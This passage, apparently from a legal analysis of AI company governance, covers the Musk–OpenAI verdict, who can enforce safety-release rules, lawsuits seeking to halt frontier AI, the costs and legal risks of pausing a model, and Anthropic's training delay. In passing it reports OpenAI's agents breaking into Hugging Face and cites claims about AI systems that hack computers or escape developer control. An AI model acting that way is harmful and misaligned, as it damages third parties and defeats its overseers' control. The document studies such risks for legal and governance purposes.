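The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026 and took three weeks. Gonzalez Rogers used an advisory jury of nine people, whose findings she was free to reject.

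The jurors had to decide whether Musk had sued in time before they could consider whether OpenAI had broken a promise. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, counted from when he discovered the wrong or should have discovered it. Since he filed in August 2024, the trust claim was too late if he should have known about the breach before August 2021. Musk said he hadn't understood what had happened until 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion. OpenAI answered that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Altman had sent Musk a draft of the terms in August 2018, and in September 2020 Musk had written publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

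On May 18 the jurors took less than two hours to agree unanimously that Musk had filed both claims too late. They never got past the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They also found that the claim against Microsoft, for helping with the alleged breach, was too late. When the verdict arrived, Gonzalez Rogers was already hearing evidence on remedies from an expert for Musk, who was explaining how he had traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations.

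The judge accepted the jury's finding and dismissed the claims. She said there was so much evidence for the finding that she "was prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk had asked for the damages to go to charity, the for-profit structure to be undone, and Altman to be removed from OpenAI's board.

The next day Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the verdict a "calendar technicality" (The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals 134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026)). The appeal would be difficult because appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, such as when Musk should have known about a breach.

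People on both sides have overstated this result, which doesn't establish that OpenAI kept its promises. The jury and the judge did not decide whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI's leaders breached one, whether Microsoft knowingly helped them do so, whether anyone was unjustly enriched, or whether OpenAI's 2025 restructuring was lawful. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defense, called the decision "substantive", and it does mean that a donor who suspects a charity of abandoning its purpose must act quickly.

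The January ruling on donor standing is one federal judge's reading of California law. It doesn't bind California's courts, and OpenAI could challenge it on appeal. The deadline that defeated Musk's suit doesn't apply to California's attorney general, who has ten years to sue. If a breach occurred in 2019, the state could sue until 2029, though Attorney General Bonta has already agreed not to oppose the restructuring.

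### Stockholders of a public benefit corporation

Under Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, a PBC's stockholders can sue over its directors' failure to balance the three interests only if the plaintiffs together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

That difference is enormous for an AI company. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares out of roughly 17 billion, which a wealthy advocacy group could afford. While OpenAI remains private, its stockholders need the full 2%. At the $852 billion valuation from March 2026, that comes to:

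$$0.02 \times \$852\text{ billion} \approx \$17\text{ billion}$$

A stock market listing would cut by a factor of about 8,500 the value of the shares that stockholders must own to sue OpenAI's directors over its mission. This is one advantage of a listing for people who worry that public investors will push the company toward profit.

Stockholders who own enough stock to sue must also meet other requirements. Most such suits are derivative, meaning that stockholders sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. The plaintiffs normally must have owned stock when the directors made the decision, so an advocacy group can't buy stock after a dangerous release and then sue over it. They must also ask the board to bring the case itself, or show that asking would be useless because at least half the directors couldn't judge the request fairly. If they meet these requirements, they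 still face the lenient test that protects a PBC's directors.

Stockholders can get some evidence before they sue. Delaware law lets them inspect minutes and other formal board materials if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing for which they have some evidence. The 2025 changes to the law made it harder to get emails and other informal records, where directors often say what they think.

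The threshold also probably prevents Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust from suing directors for failing to balance the mission against other interests. The Trust can elect most of the directors, so it could replace those who ignored the mission. But its single Class T share is far less than 2% of the stock and has no claim on profits, so it seems unlikely to be worth $2 million. The OpenAI Foundation meets the threshold because it owns about a quarter of the company.

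Section 367 covers only suits over the balancing duty. If a charter contains a separate rule, such as Fernhill's, a stockholder with one share should be able to sue for breach of that rule. OpenAI's mission-only rule for safety decisions is harder to classify. A small stockholder would argue that it is a separate rule. The company would point out that the charter presents it as the result of balancing, and argue that Section 367's ownership threshold therefore applies. No Delaware court has decided the question.

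### People who can enforce a purpose trust

A Delaware court can appoint someone to enforce a purpose trust if the trust agreement names nobody to do so. Anthropic's trust allows the company and certain long-standing stockholders to enforce it.

If the trustees became too friendly with Anthropic's management and stopped paying attention to safety, the parties entitled to sue them would be Anthropic itself, which that management runs, and investors who profit from its releases. A better agreement would also give the right to sue to an organization with no stake in the company, such as a university or a safety nonprofit, and set aside money for its legal costs.

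Even a perfect enforcer could only make the trustees obey the trust agreement. If Anthropic refused to seat a director whom the trust had elected, the trustees themselves would have to sue the company. They would have a good chance of winning, since the Court of Chancery has a fast procedure for deciding who belongs on a board. That procedure wouldn't help them stop the release of a dangerous model, because a lawfully seated director can still vote for it.

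### The public, and the suit by Public Citizen

Members of the public normally can't enforce a charity's purpose or a PBC's charter. On November 12, 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits instead used California's unfair competition law to sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked for an order barring the companies from further development of their most advanced models (Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026)).

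The law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful: building AI that improves itself, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the health or property of the whole community.

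Much of the evidence comes from the companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning, in a November amendment to its prospectus, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Plaintiffs can use a company's candid public warnings about its product against it, which unfortunately gives companies a reason to say less.

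The plaintiffs face several obstacles. Since 2004, this law has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms of AI (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). That may be enough, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer on the grounds that the association's staff had spent time countering the insurer's policy. But money spent on the lawsuit itself doesn't count.

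The plaintiffs must also persuade a judge that the companies are doing something unlawful or unfair. No California statute bans the development of artificial general intelligence. A private plaintiff who sues over a public nuisance generally has to show a special injury, different in kind from everyone else's, and extinction would injure everyone in the same way. The plaintiffs have a stronger case over past events, such as OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, but Hugging Face was the most direct victim of that attack.

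The remedy the nonprofits seek may be their largest obstacle. They want one judge to halt the main work of five companies, and California courts sometimes refuse to use this law to settle complicated economic policy questions that they think belong to legislators. A narrower order, such as one requiring better containment during cyber tests, would be easier to defend. As of November 13, the companies had not filed a response and no court had ruled.

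State attorneys general can use consumer law too, and they don't have to show that they lost property. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, and in September asked for an order barring new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states sued in October, seeking to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, but it is unclear whether the lawsuit contributed to the pause.

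These suits don't depend on a company having a mission, so they can't enforce a promise such as the release rule unless the company has advertised that promise to customers and broken it.

### Getting an order before the release

Suppose Fernhill's charter contains the release rule. On Monday the board votes five to two for the release, with only two of the four independent directors in favor. The chief executive ignores the rule and schedules the launch for Friday.

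Any stockholder who learns about this in time could ask the Court of Chancery for a temporary restraining order, a short emergency order that keeps things as they are until a fuller hearing. Delaware law expressly lets a stockholder seek to stop a corporation from doing something it has no power to do, and the court can hear an urgent request within days. The judge could see that the release got two of the three independent votes the rule requires without having to understand biology or decide whether the filters work. A stockholder who argued that Fernhill had failed to balance public safety against profit would have a much harder case and might still be gathering evidence on Friday.

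The two dissenting directors know about the launch, but under *Schoon* they can't sue on the company's behalf just because they are directors. If they own Fernhill stock, they can sue as stockholders. Otherwise, they could argue that the company has taken away their right to vote on the release, but that claim, though plausible, is untested and would be risky to rely on that week. The nonprofit with the Class S share is better placed because Fernhill's charter lets it sue in its own name.

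Delaware's attorney general could also act, because the statute that protects stockholders in this situation lets the attorney general ask a court to stop any corporation, charitable or not, from transacting "unauthorized business". The office would have to hear about the launch, understand it and decide to get involved within four days. If a charity controlled Fernhill, the charity's directors and the attorney general could sue over its failure to act, but that would take longer because they would have to show that the failure betrayed the charity's purpose.

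A plaintiff may need money as well as standing. A court that halts a business decision usually requires the plaintiff to post a bond, which compensates the company if the order turns out to be wrong. If a two-week delay would cost Fernhill $10 million, the judge could set the bond at that amount. States are usually exempt, but a small nonprofit could persuade the judge and still not get the order because it couldn't afford the bond.

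Fernhill can deal with most of this in advance by adding a few sentences to the rule:

> The corporation must give every independent director and the holder of the Class S share 14 days' written notice before it releases a model that has failed the safety test. Any of them may sue in their own name to stop a release that would break this rule. The corporation agrees that such a release would cause irreparable harm and will not ask for a bond of more than $10,000.

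A judge could still set a higher bond. The promise about irreparable harm is more likely to be enforced than the similar one at Ben & Jerry's, because Delaware judges often enforce such clauses. But if a new investor has replaced the independent directors, their replacements are unlikely to sue, and the nonprofit may be the only party left that wants to. If the chief executive launches a model without giving notice, even the nonprofit will be too late to stop the release and can only ask the judge to order the model taken offline.

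## Obstacles facing a board that decides to halt or delay

Suppose Fernhill's new model gets only two of the three independent votes it needs under the release rule. The chief executive respects the rule and withholds the model, and nobody disputes that the refusal is valid. Fernhill still has to pay its suppliers and keep its customers, and its staff can leave.

Few of these obstacles could make the halt unlawful. A board breaks the law if it halts a release for corrupt reasons, misleads investors about the halt, arranges it with competitors or defies a valid government order. If the halt breaks a contract, the company can usually settle the matter by paying for the other side's loss. Most of the obstacles are expenses, but a company may be unable to afford even a lawful halt.

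### Suits by stockholders

In the 1960s the Chicago Cubs were the only major league baseball team without floodlights, and they were losing money. A minority stockholder, William Shlensky, sued to make them play at night. He alleged that Philip Wrigley, who owned about 80% of the stock, thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about the neighborhood around the stadium. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), an Illinois appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit. It saw no fraud, illegality or conflict of interest and reasoned that a declining neighborhood might eventually hurt the team.

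The business judgment rule would also protect Fernhill's directors if a stockholder sued over the decision to withhold the model, and they have a better reason for their decision than Wrigley did. The stockholder would have a better chance if they found a conflict of interest, such as a director who voted against the launch and had money in the competitor. Even then, a judge would be far more likely to award damages than to order Fernhill to launch a model that had failed the company's own safety test.

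### Computing power that a company must pay for

Anthropic's stock market filings show in detail what an AI company owes while it delays a model. On November 10, 2026, the company reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
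|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | about $381 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | $30 billion |

Of the $895.4 billion in commitments Anthropic reported, $213.8 billion came with conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Roughly three quarters of the total has neither. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) explains that the total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic owes much of its cloud spending however little its customers use, while many of those customers can cut back or leave with little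 or no notice.

A halt would cost Anthropic the revenue its next model would have earned. The computing commitments aren't part of that cost, because Anthropic owes the money whether or not it releases the model. But they make the lost revenue harder to bear, because the company can't cut its computing bill to match. It can still use the idle chips to run older models or do safety research.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, and it made an operating loss of $567 million after spending $5 billion on short-term computing, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. At that rate it would take in $68 billion a year, slightly less than the commitments due in the next 12 months. But Mowshowitz calculated from the October prospectus that it had $131 billion on hand, even before it sold shares to the public.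 That alone would cover the coming year's commitments almost twice over:

$$\frac{131}{70.7} \approx 1.85$$

The company also has salaries and other bills to pay, but it could clearly afford to hold back one model for several months. Amodei has said that Anthropic plans its computing purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can pay for them even if demand is weak. That margin would also help during a halt. It will matter more after 2027, when the commitments rise to an average of $117 billion a year and growth, according to the prospectus, is expected to slow.

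Some of Anthropic's financing also depends on its performance. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which are redacted in the public contract. A long enough halt could cause Anthropic to miss them. The chipmaker Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash rent for chips. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if issued during a "Breach Period." If Anthropic issued the full amount during such a period, it would owe about $1.7 billion more in interest in the first year. A shortage of cash might put Anthropic in breach, though a delayed model would not do so by itself.

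### Promises to customers

Customers usually buy access to the models a provider already offers, so delaying a new one seldom breaks a promise to them. Withdrawing a model that customers already use is riskier. A provider that signed a one-year contract to supply a particular model to a chain of hospitals, then withdrew it early, would probably owe the chain the cost of switching to another provider. Many contracts excuse a party from performing if a government order prevents it, but a board's own decision to stop would rarely qualify.

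Directors of a Delaware corporation may weigh the damages for breaking a contract like any other cost, but they can't decide whether to obey a statute that way. In *Frederick Hsu Living Trust v. ODN Holding* (2017), Vice Chancellor Laster recognized that a company can sometimes do better by breaking a contract and paying damages.

### Models that a partner already holds

A halt is less useful if another company has the right to use the model. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that Microsoft would keep rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence, with "appropriate safety guardrails". The announcement left open whether Microsoft could use a finished model if OpenAI's safety committee had blocked its release.

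OpenAI's 2025 deal with Microsoft took away one way for the board to withhold a model. Microsoft's earlier license excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the nonprofit's board decided when OpenAI had built it. The board could have kept Microsoft from using a model by declaring it AGI. Under the 2025 terms, an independent panel of experts has to verify the declaration.

Microsoft has already deployed an OpenAI model without the required approval. The companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review major releases. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India before the board approved it. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it, describing the test as small.

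Fernhill's Class S clause requires the nonprofit's consent to any new license, but it cannot cancel rights that Fernhill sold before adopting the clause. A safety halt would limit those rights only if the original contract provided for it, and a partner investing billions will want a discount for accepting that term.

### What a listed company must tell investors

Fernhill's investors have a better chance of winning a suit over what the company said about the halt than over the halt itself. Federal securities law forbids a company to mislead investors about anything important to them, and the business judgment rule is no defense. Suppose Fernhill is listed, and a week after the board's refusal the chief executive tells analysts that the new model is "on track" for June. Investors who bought shares relying on that remark could sue once the halt became public and the share price fell.

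Saying nothing about a halt is safer, up to a point, because no federal rule requires companies to announce every important event immediately. Nasdaq generally expects prompt disclosure of news likely to move the share price, but it allows some delay while a company can keep the news confidential. Directors who know about an undisclosed halt must not trade on it. The nonprofit that holds the Class S share should sign a confidentiality agreement, because a listed company generally can't give important news to selected stockholders before everyone else. None of these rules would require Fernhill to publish technical details of how its model helps make a weapon.

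The law holds a company to a stricter standard when it sells shares. If a prospectus omits an important fact that the law requires, buyers can recover their losses without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Anthropic completed the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026), and ten days later Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model. If the shares fall sharply, plaintiffs' lawyers will want to know when the company decided on the delay and what it told investors about it in the prospectus. A six-week delay may be too short to count as an important fact.

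### Agreeing with rivals to stop

Fernhill's directors would find it much easier to wait if the competitor waited too, but arranging this with the competitor could violate antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually rule an agreement to limit output illegal without considering whether it had benefits. Executives can go to prison for the worst violations, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

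Safety is a poor antitrust defense for companies that agree with each other to pause. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, because antitrust law does not let competitors defend a restraint by claiming that "competition itself is unreasonable". A judge could treat a short pause differently if the model might help someone make a biological weapon, and prosecutors might choose not to bring a case. But customers could still sue, and the companies would be relying on an untested legal theory with enormous damages at stake.

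Some options carry less antitrust risk. Each company can decide on its own to wait. Companies can share research on safety tests or help write a common standard through a fair and open process, as long as each remains free to decide what to release. They can also lobby together for a law that makes everyone stop, since antitrust law protects efforts to persuade the government. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for roughly this kind of legislation, with required risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the pace of development.

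The promise in the "OpenAI Charter" to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to artificial general intelligence raises the same problem. OpenAI could stop work on its own, but an agreement with the other project about which of them stops and which continues would need careful legal review and probably government approval.

### A government that objects to limits

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, and the two later disagreed over its terms. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. After Anthropic refused to concede, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. The restrictions cover the military's own use of Claude and defense contractors' use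 of it in Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts and got opposite results. In August 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao formed the majority, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026).

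The rulings can coexist because they concern different laws. The appeals court's reasoning is more troubling for a board that may want to halt a model. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A board that can withdraw a model has that kind of ability. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors unsure of their position.

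The designation did not make Anthropic's refusal illegal. The company kept its limits and lost business. Refusing an order to supply a model, however, could be illegal. During the dispute, Pentagon officials also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president make companies accept and prioritize defense orders. No court has decided whether the president could use it to obtain a model that a company's board had decided not to release.

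The government has also forced a halt. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. An executive order that month had said it created no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

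A binding order can make a halt easier for a cautious board. It gives the company a better excuse for not fulfilling its customer contracts, and it may bind competitors too. But the board doesn't control when such an order begins or ends, and the officials who issue it may have aims other than safety.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Sam Altman as chief executive and from the board, and removed Greg Brockman as its chair. They had the legal power to do this because a majority of the directors could choose the officers and remove a fellow director, and no investor could overrule them. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal, and OpenAI reported in March 2024 that the firm thought the board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

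The board lost control of events over the weekend. Brockman resigned on Friday. By early Monday the directors had chosen an outside chief executive, Emmett Shear, and Microsoft had announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened in a letter to follow the two men, and wrote that Microsoft had assured the signatories of jobs. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced a deal for Altman to return. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

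OpenAI's staff had a lot of money at stake. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the share sale they were waiting for valued the company at nearly three times its price a year earlier. During the crisis, some outside investors considered writing their stakes down to zero. Altman had once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

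When an executive told OpenAI's directors that they had a duty not to let the company die, Helen Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. She had a point as a matter of charity law, but if the directors had held out, the research would have continued at Microsoft, an ordinary for-profit corporation. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, described Microsoft's position relative to OpenAI that week as "below them, above them, around them". Microsoft already had a license to OpenAI's models and enough computing power to run them, and it was about to get most of the people who had built them.

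This is weaker evidence about halting a model than people often assume. The directors had dismissed a popular leader and given almost no explanation. Staff might react differently if a board showed them that a model had failed a biological weapons test and asked for three more months. Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's safety committee later delayed models without pushback, which suggests they might. Fernhill's directors should explain any refusal to the staff the same day, in as much detail as safety allows.

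### Why a company can't hold its staff

OpenAI could not have stopped its employees from leaving. California law has voided agreements not to work for a competitor since 1872, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the California Supreme Court rejected even limited restrictions of this kind. Since 2024, state law has also made these agreements unenforceable no matter where the employee signed them.

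Departing employees cannot legally take trade secrets, which include a model's weights and unpublished training methods. This restriction normally slows down the company that hires them, but it would have slowed Microsoft less because its license already covered much of OpenAI's technology.

Competitors can't solve the problem of employees leaving during a pause by promising not to hire each other's staff. In 2010 the Justice Department made Apple, Google and four other companies give up agreements not to recruit one another's employees, and four of them later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by the workers.

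Companies can still give employees reasons to stay. Those who leave usually lose their unvested stock, though holding that stock also makes them care about the share price. Anthropic's Class E stock disappears if its holder joins a rival, according to Rijo, but the employee would lose only some limited votes.

### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the way companies abandon social aims under market pressure. In a 2017 paper, *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, they argued that it can happen even when most stockholders dislike the result.

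Suppose a bidder offers to buy a clean company and make it more profitable by polluting. A stockholder would gain $10,000 by accepting. She would give up $50,000 to prevent the pollution if the choice were hers alone, but there is only a one in 10,000 chance that her shares will decide the outcome. If she cares about the harm only so far as she is responsible for it, she counts it as:

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \$50{,}000 = \$5$$

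The shareholder accepts the bidder's offer, and so do thousands of others who reason the same way. Directors who want to keep their jobs expect this and have the company pollute before a bidder arrives. Many also believe, often wrongly, that the law requires it.

A founder can block this process with unequal votes, a strict charter or a foundation that controls the board. Anthropic and OpenAI have used versions of these defenses. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the defenses miss the main threat, which comes from "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who own large stakes in the company. Like stockholders, they profit when the company takes risks, but they can also cripple it by withdrawing their labor or computing power. A trust that picks the directors can't stop them from doing so. Fried and Reiter blame the events of 2023 on directors who were too bold,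 whereas *Amoral Drift* attributes those events to the pressure the directors faced.

The chapter suggests changing how these groups are paid. Employees could receive more shares if the company met safety goals and fewer if it had accidents, with an outside body such as Anthropic's trust assessing its safety record. A company could also issue bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals, and use the money to pay staff and suppliers in cash instead of stock. But some dangers appear long after a three-year pay plan has ended, and few investors want a bond that loses them money when the company meets its social goals.

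The theory explains the events of November 2023 well, but it was written partly to explain them, and the chapter describes its account of OpenAI as speculative. It also assumes that staff and suppliers will use their leverage for profit, when scarce employees can use theirs to push for safety. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and claims that those companies then took more interest in the practice. As Anthropic's chief executive, he has an obvious reason to tell the story this way, but a company that competes for researchers who worry about AI does risk losing them if it ignores their concerns.

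Anthropic's conduct also doesn't fit well with the idea that nobody can resist drift. It kept its limits on military use and lost government business as a result. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Amodei listed other sacrifices, including holding back a model called Mythos for four months and turning away Chinese-controlled firms. But the theory allows for some sacrifices. It predicts that companies will give up less as doing so becomes more expensive, and Anthropic made these choices while its revenue was growing extremely fast.

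### Anthropic delays a training run

On November 30, 2026, 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Ortutay (2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*) reported that no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safeguards could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

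A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The announcement shows that Anthropic was willing to slow down somewhat on its own, just after it had sold shares to investors who expect it to grow.

The training delay probably has little direct effect on AI progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thought its model slightly underestimated the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so much of the progress still happens. The group expected a larger effect from another of Amodei's commitments, an experiment in which Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. If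 Anthropic kept observing this wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later.

Amodei calls a six-week pause "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and the forecasters may both be right, since a company that delays can lose much of its lead without much changing when the technology arrives. One reader of the forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the pause was real, or whether Anthropic would have spent those weeks refining models it had already trained.

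It is not publicly known who made the decision. In the passage announcing it, Amodei writes that "we" decided and mentions neither the board nor the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Management may have decided alone, which Anthropic's scaling policy allows for most deployments. The delay is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give something up for safety, but not much evidence about whether the directors could impose a delay that those leaders opposed. It was also easier than refusing to release a finished model, which customers may be waiting for and which has already cost a great deal to train.

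### How long Fernhill can wait

Suppose Fernhill has $120 million in cash. Its older models bring in $35 million a month, and its monthly costs are $50 million, including $30 million for computing power it has to buy whether or not it uses it. It loses $15 million a month, so it can hold back the new model for eight months. If the competitor launches at the start of the delay and takes 40% of Fernhill's revenue, that revenue falls to $21 million a month, the monthly loss grows to $29 million, and the cash lasts about four months.

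If Fernhill's cloud contract had let it hand back half of its computing power during a safety halt, the monthly loss would be $14 million instead, and the cash would last more than eight months even after the competitor's launch. The contract would need only a short clause:

> If Fernhill withholds or withdraws a model that has failed the safety test, Fernhill may return up to half of its reserved computing capacity, without charge, until the model passes or Fernhill abandons it.

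Contracts with customers and partners need a different clause, one that lets Fernhill suspend any model that fails the test and ends their right to use it during the suspension. Fernhill could also set aside cash for bonuses to employees who stay through a halt, because stock bonuses would be worth least during a halt. The cloud provider will charge for the right to return capacity, and much more if Fernhill doesn't ask until after the model has failed.
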